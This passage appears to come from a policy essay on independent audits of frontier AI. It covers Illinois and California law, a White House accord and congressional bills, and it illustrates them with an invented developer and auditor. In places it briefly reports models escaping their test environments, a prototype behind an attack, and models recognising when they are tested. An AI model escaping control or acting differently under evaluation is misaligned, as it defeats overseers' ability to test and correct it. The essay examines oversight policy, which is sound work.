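The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards, the security of the weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to serious incidents. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain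 serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The audit doesn't cover biased hiring software or unhealthy dependence on chatbots.

The Act covers models that a developer never sells. Its definition of a frontier model depends on computing power, and the framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An auditor could therefore ask how a developer had controlled an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, if the prototype exceeded the computing threshold. The EU's AI Act may not apply to such a model.

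The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible;
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the audit firm manages such conflicts;
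- the methods and the kinds of information used;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The Act doesn't specify how sure the auditor has to be. A finding that Marlow, the invented developer, had substantially complied could give reasonable assurance or only limited assurance. Because the report has to describe the methods, a careful reader could probably tell which level the finding gives.

### Access, competence and independence

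The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on site and keep them confidential, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions, the same as those of the secure reading room described earlier, could slow a large audit considerably.

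The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. Keel, the invented auditor, could argue that it can't assess Marlow's internal controls without talking to the people who operate them, but Marlow could reply that employees are not "materials". Access to the model is even less certain. If Marlow's framework promises only that a committee will review test results, Keel could check that promise by reading the committee's minutes, without querying the chatbot.

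An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The developer judges this when it hires the auditor, since no state body approves auditors in advance. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditing has no equivalent of the detailed rules that financial auditors have under a very similar name.

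The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. It also doesn't limit the other services an auditor may sell to the developer, set a cooling-off period for staff who move between the two, or require the developer to change auditors periodically.

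As written, these rules are looser than the ones that failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Illinois does require a published report that names the auditors, which could help.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

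The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the permitted redactions. By contrast, the EU's AI Office normally receives the unredacted risk report under the Code of Practice. The Illinois attorney general could presumably seek the full report in a lawsuit, and the developer must keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

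Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders will know which developers should have an audit on their websites and can easily spot any that don't. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring software. The Illinois reports may take time to appear, because the Act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the work.

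A developer that skips the audit, publishes a deficient document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.05% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A thorough audit of a frontier developer might cost more than the fine for skipping it the first time, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The Act has no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

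Pritzker said before the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Illinois could then accept compliance with the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### When the framework is weak

Illinois requires a developer to define its thresholds for dangerous abilities but lets it decide where to put them. Suppose that Keel reads Marlow's own test records and finds that the chatbot gave usable weapons instructions in 12 of 2,000 answers, or 0.6%. Marlow released it anyway. The result of the audit then depends on which of these sentences Marlow had put in its framework:

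1. "Marlow will not release a model that gives usable instructions in more than 0.1% of weapons tests."
2. "Marlow will consider the results of weapons tests before each release."

Under the first sentence, Keel would have to report a material deviation, and Marlow could face a penalty for breaking its framework. Under the second, Marlow would pass if minutes showed that the committee had discussed the 12 answers. The chatbot is equally dangerous in both cases, but Marlow risks a penalty only if it made the more precise promise. Brundage and colleagues likewise argued that auditing companies against their own policies rewards vagueness.

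Some features of the Act counteract this. A framework that said nothing about thresholds or safeguards would fail, because the Act requires the developer to address them. Frameworks are public, so researchers can compare Marlow's with its competitors' and point out what is missing. If Marlow replaced the first sentence with the weaker second one, it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

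Keel could also report that the framework was too vague to protect anyone. The Act doesn't prohibit this, but the recommendations it calls for concern how well the developer follows the rules, not whether the rules are good enough. An auditor hoping for next year's contract would have little reason to volunteer the criticism. The state could reduce the problem by setting minimum content for frameworks, but it would then have to settle technical questions that the Act leaves to developers.

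### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had civil immunity if the model caused harm. A later version replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

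CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and proposed a state commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could have enough expertise to judge standards for everything from health care to transport. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the plan for state standards from the bill.

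The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) keeps only one provision on liability, a rule about evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Marlow could show a jury Keel's report, but the injured person's lawyer could argue that Keel had tested the wrong version or never opened the incident logs.

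This gives developers a better reason to want a good audit than immunity would have. If any valid certificate had protected Marlow completely, its best choice would have been the cheapest and easiest one to get. The enacted rule could also make auditors more careful. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) warned that injured people could call auditors as witnesses or even sue them alongside the developer. In the earlier inequality, this raises *L*, the loss an auditor faces if someone discovers that its report was too lenient.

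### What an IVO must show

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for becoming an IVO. An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, its proposed tests and metrics, and enough documents for the agency to check its claims. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, whether its staff have the necessary technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

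An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an IVO for reasons that include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

The law sets no date for the first designation and no minimum experience for applicants. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, complained about this in a letter two weeks before the signing. It argued that an applicant would not need accreditation, a record of similar work or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts might trust the auditor because the state had chosen it. The Alliance's members include OpenAI, which had supported the compulsory audit in Illinois.

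The agency can still answer much of this criticism when it writes the criteria. For example, it could require applicants to have an outside body check their test methods or to hold accreditation. However, the existing ISO accreditation for certifying management systems would be weak evidence of skill at testing frontier models.

The Alliance also argued that the rule about evidence would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, since a developer without one might look careless in court. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish fault. Legislators left that out, although the law provides that failing to meet an identified standard does not by itself make a company liable. The law does not define how a standard becomes "identified", so courts may have to decide which audits count.

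### What the register records

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors have to provide:

- their business name and contact details;
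- the California laws under which they conduct audits;
- any certifications or accreditations;
- a description of their services in no more than 500 words;
- their operating procedure, with the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate.

The agency publishes this information and gives each auditor a number. The law doesn't provide for an examination, a minimum level of experience or a review of the auditor's methods before registration. The register therefore records who auditors are and what they claim about themselves, but not whether they are competent. A buyer could still check whether an auditor's operating procedure cites evidence for its methods.

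The law addresses competence through rules of conduct that apply after registration. A registered auditor must assign people who together have the skills for the particular audit, and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The auditor's report to the auditee must state what it could not assess and where it lacked access. The law doesn't require anyone to publish that report.

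California's conflict rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not check its own work or have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee is allowed. People working on an audit may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the auditee during the audit. The auditor may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the auditee in the previous 12 months.

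The 2025 version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job at a company for a year after auditing it, but legislators dropped that rule. Someone at Keel could now sign off Marlow's audit and apply for a job at Marlow a few days later. The ban on job talks during an audit prevents an explicit bargain, but the auditor can still hope for a job, and that hope may influence them just as much.

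Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the auditor may not stop its employees from doing so or punish them for it. After a complaint, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Removal would be a serious penalty for a firm that relied on compliance audits, because it could no longer sell them in California. But the agency doesn't have to inspect auditors' work without a complaint, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that complaints may be rare.

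Licensed accountants also have to register, but those who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting the law's rules on reports and independence. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them, so an accounting firm and a research laboratory doing the same audit would answer to different bodies.

The fees could be a burden for small auditors. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it. If the fees had to raise $5 million a year and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year.

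### Would a register create trust or distrust?

Supporters see the register as preparation for audits that the law may later require. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, compares AI audits to the financial audits that let investors rely on a company's accounts. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the register would help businesses that have never commissioned such an audit find a qualified auditor. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that the two bills together would start to settle who can credibly evaluate AI and what they should measure. It also favored standards that experts could update, arguing that technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The August amendments removed the commission that it hoped would write those standards.

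The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to AB 1405. In 2025, it and other industry groups wrote to legislators that the bill came before there were comprehensive standards or enough qualified auditors. They predicted inconsistent and possibly useless audits, which would damage trust in AI and auditing. In another letter, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They thought it mattered more for auditors to belong to a regulated profession, with agreed standards and penalties for misconduct, than to be third parties.

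The enacted law addresses part of this objection with conflict-of-interest rules, a complaints process and removal for misconduct, but it does not set the missing audit standards. Two registered auditors could examine the same company by different methods and reach opposite conclusions while both following the law.

Distrust is most likely if buyers mistake registration for approval. AB 1405 addresses this risk by requiring the state's website to state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. But it also requires auditors to display their registration numbers in all their advertising, and a hospital manager who never visits the website may take the number as a sign of approval. Requiring the same disclaimer in the advertisements would have been a simple remedy.

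The argument for waiting is weaker, because auditors can't develop good standards without doing audits, and companies have few reasons to pay for audits that nobody asks for. A public collection of operating procedures could help standards emerge by letting auditors and their critics compare the procedures. The Chamber's coalition preferred to encourage voluntary assessments first, but the public could judge their quality only if companies chose to publish them.

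TechNet, another trade association, opposed SB 813 because states might end up with incompatible rules. It pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and provides for a study of licensing. A licence would combine the two Californian ideas, since the state would test auditors' competence and bar those who failed. That would protect buyers better than a register, but it could leave very few auditors in a field already short of specialists. A licensing body, like an accreditation body, would lack validated audit methods to test applicants on.

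### Keel audits Marlow in 2028

Suppose Marlow has trained a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies, which for Marlow is 31 March. Keel wants to do the audit and also wants California to designate it as an IVO.

| Rule | What Keel must show | What remains undefined |
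|---|---|---|
| Illinois: competence | Demonstrated competence and experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts | How much experience is enough |
| Illinois: independence | No financial interest between Keel and Marlow, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result | Whether consulting work or free use of Marlow's API counts as a financial interest |
| Illinois: method | An audit that follows generally accepted standards and best practices | Which standards apply to frontier AI, what level of assurance Keel must reach and what period the audit covers |
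| California: IVO designation (optional) | Qualifications, sound methods, management of conflicts and freedom from Marlow's control | The detailed criteria, due by 1 January 2028, and the date of the first designation |
| California: register (compulsory from 2029) | Nothing in 2028, unless the register opens early and Keel chooses to join | The fee, and any further professional standards the agency adopts |

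Keel can do the Illinois audit without approval from California. Designation as an IVO might help persuade Marlow, and later a court, that Keel is competent, but Illinois doesn't have to accept it as proof. Keel's competence may not get a real test in Illinois unless the attorney general sues Marlow for failing to have a proper audit.

Keel will also have little to examine in the first audit. Illinois doesn't require Marlow to follow a framework until 1 January 2028, so an audit that began in April could cover only three months of compliance. California's law has nearly the same thresholds, so it probably wouldn't have required one any earlier. If Marlow had voluntarily adopted a framework before then, Keel could ask for the older records, but Marlow might argue that they were not "reasonably necessary" for auditing compliance with the Illinois rules.

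In 2029, Keel would have to register in California before auditing Marlow's compliance with that state's frontier AI law. It is less clear whether Keel would have to register to repeat only the Illinois audit. California's definition covers audits of controls necessary for compliance with "state law", which presumably means its own law, but Marlow would use largely the same controls to comply in both states, so registering would be safer.

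The Californian rules would then limit whom Keel could send. Keel could assign an engineer who had left Marlow's release team eight months earlier to an Illinois audit, but not to a Californian audit of the release process. That engineer may know better than anyone else at Keel which of Marlow's records to ask for.

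## The White House accord and bills in Congress

Illinois won't require an outside audit until 2028, but six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They made the promise in an accord that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

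*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

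### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
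2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

At Marlow, the invented developer, the first layer might be a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Marlow's own checking team would send test questions through the filter every week. Keel, the outside auditor, would repeat some of those tests, read the incident log and report to the board committee, which could then ask why a known fault had not been fixed.

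Under this wording, Keel would judge the filter by what Marlow intended it to do. If Marlow intended to stop 90% of weapons questions, a filter that let through one in ten would be operating as intended. Developers with modest aims therefore fare better under the accord, much as those with vague frameworks do under the Illinois law.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also gives companies some leeway. Testing a new model could not show whether the company's monitoring covers all the copies its staff use, which is the kind of question the third layer raises.

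### The December deadlines

The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
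- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The White House list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which is weaker on the board review than on the rest. The companies "committed" to the standards but only "will aim" to hold the board review meeting.

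Because of the order of the dates, the first board review may have little outside evidence to consider. A company could hire its auditor on the last day of December and hold the review a month later. The standards the auditor needs to judge the company against might not exist until the day of the review.

It is not yet clear which companies have chosen an auditor, and the Jerusalem Post's report names none. Anthropic and OpenAI seem best placed to meet the deadline, since outside evaluators already have some access to both companies' internal systems. But those arrangements may not count. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement mentions only an "external auditor". METR, which works with both companies, takes no payment from developers and so could not be "hired" in the usual sense, though Accenture, Anthropic's other large partner, could be.

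### What the companies did not promise

The accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, or which models, records and staff the auditor may see. It sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require a company to publish any findings, even though the signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence.

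Marlow could therefore claim to have kept its word even if it hired a consultancy that had helped design its filter, showed the consultancy a week of logs, received the report in 2028 and kept the report private.

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, made a similar criticism in November. She wrote that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She thinks the real test will come when an auditor finds a serious flaw and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. Schellman sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gaps is accurate, as the accord's short text shows.

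Desai also warned that if assessments become too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part. This is a reason to match the extent of an assessment to the risk, but it hardly applies to the six signatories, which can afford whatever an audit costs.

### The case for starting without a law

A voluntary accord can take effect quickly. The companies have three months after signing it to hire their auditors, while Illinois gave developers about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit requirement. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

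Both sides would also learn from early audits. Keel might discover that it needs to interview Marlow's engineers, or that its preferred test gives a different result every time. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and they can change a method at their next meeting, whereas amending a statute could take years.

Perhaps the best reason for caution about legislation is that methods for assessing AI systems are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge" and finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. If a law had required a particular test for deception in 2024, developers might still be running it on models that now recognise when they are being tested.

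However, a law can settle who may audit, what access they get and who reads the report, and leave the testing methods to the auditors. Fathom, an advocacy group, praises one of the bills in Congress for licensing competing auditors without writing a single testing method into the statute. Immature methods don't explain why the accord has no rule on conflicts of interest, since other professions worked out such rules long ago.

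The argument from learning also depends on companies sharing what they learn. If each report goes only to the company's own board, Keel's discoveries at Marlow will not help a competitor's auditor unless Marlow chooses to mention them at one of the regular meetings. The signatories could fix this without any law by publishing each audit's scope, methods and limits. They could start from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's existing standard for outside evaluations.

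Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, disagree about how far the accord goes towards solving the problem. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves room for Amodei's view, because it says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

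### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act draft

Members of Congress had already proposed much more detailed rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 112 would require large frontier developers, defined by the same computing power and revenue thresholds as in Illinois, to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

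| | White House accord | Section 112 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Not defined | Only bodies licensed by the director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre |
| Independence | "Independent", without a definition | Proof of independence from the AI industry, with reports on funding and revenue |
| Access | Not defined | Unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary |
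| Timing | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Within a year of the law's enactment, then every six months |
| Who gets the report | A committee of the company's board | The director of CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

To get a licence, Keel would have to submit its proposed tests and metrics, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The director would have to find the plan adequate for every category of catastrophic risk in the draft, from weapons to loss of control. The director would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made Keel's methods obsolete, or if models that Keel had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

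The access rules are stronger than those in Illinois, which mention only "materials". Marlow could impose security measures only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and Keel's report would have to describe any material limit. If Marlow went 90 days without a licensed auditor, the maximum penalty would be $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Keel would also have to keep watching between audits, to help catch drift. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, Keel would have seven days to tell the director.

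The most ambitious part of the draft is its criterion. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, but Keel would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough. The draft calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In the simplest case, with one possible catastrophe and everything measured in money, Marlow would pass if

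*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose that Marlow's chatbot would bring benefits worth $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. Marlow would pass if Keel put the probability at 2%, since the expected harm would be $10 billion, and fail if Keel put it at 5%, which makes the expected harm $25 billion. Nobody has a method that can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. The rule would also tolerate more danger from a more useful model, and many people would find a 2% chance of catastrophe unacceptable whatever the benefits.

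The draft would mostly keep the usual payment arrangement, since the developer would hire its own IVO and presumably pay it. An IVO whose income came entirely from a handful of developers might struggle to prove its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", so the regulations would have to specify which kinds of funding are allowed.

Under the draft, Marlow could still replace a strict auditor with another licensed one. A lenient report would be easier to discover, because the director could order another audit to "reproduce or validate" the first, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But Marlow would apparently choose the second auditor too.

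Under the draft, Keel could lose its licence for lenient auditing, and with it the right to do this work anywhere in the country. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited, unless somebody proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to audit frontier models, since a single claim could bankrupt them. Protection this broad also removes a reason to be careful. California took the opposite approach by letting courts consider the quality of an audit.

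The public would see less than in Illinois. The draft requires the developer to publish its safety framework but not the audit, and would exempt audit reports given to the director from freedom of information requests. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators would then have to reconsider rules written while the methods were immature, with only about two years of audits to learn from.

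### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

The July version kept the licensed IVOs but changed which developers they would scrutinize most closely. Developers covered by the bill would undergo yearly outside audits, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, which puts the threshold for "very large" developers at $5 billion in revenue. IVOs would assess on an ongoing basis whether very large developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would have faced twice-yearly audits under the June draft but would not face the ongoing assessments under the July bill.

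The higher threshold may be a concession to the shortage of auditors. PolicyRisk notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would monitor whether the market had enough capacity. The bill also includes rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

An IVO's warning could lead the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that this power extends to models used only inside the company, so it could cover a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Violating an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million.

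In a statement from Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions. AVERI exists to promote audits of frontier AI, so its approval is unsurprising, but Purser had criticised the June draft and still wanted improvements.

The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier AI. Other states could not have copied the Illinois audit requirement, even if the federal one proved weak. Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The revision would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

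### Government approval and government evaluators

Two other proposals rely more directly on the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, Transformer reports. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers decide whether to let the government test their models before release. Compulsory approval would give outside findings much more force, because Marlow could not launch its chatbot first and argue about the results later. Any delay or mistake by the testers would also do Marlow far more harm. Because the bill requires approval only for release, it would not by itself catch a dangerous model that a developer never meant to sell.

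The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already admit outside evaluators, but the companies negotiate the terms and can end the arrangement. If the law gave companies no say over which official came, evaluators would have less reason to fear losing access after a harsh report.

Government evaluators would still be open to political pressure and to influence from the staff they sit beside. The government would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire people who understand frontier models. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. By then, the companies' own pilots should have produced some evidence about what embedded evaluators can find.

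The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could do as much for auditing as a direct requirement. If a company such as Marlow had to pay for damage done by an escaped agent, it would have a reason to hire the auditor most likely to find and report the fault beforehand, at least if it expected the damages to exceed the cost of fixing the fault.

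None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. Any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.
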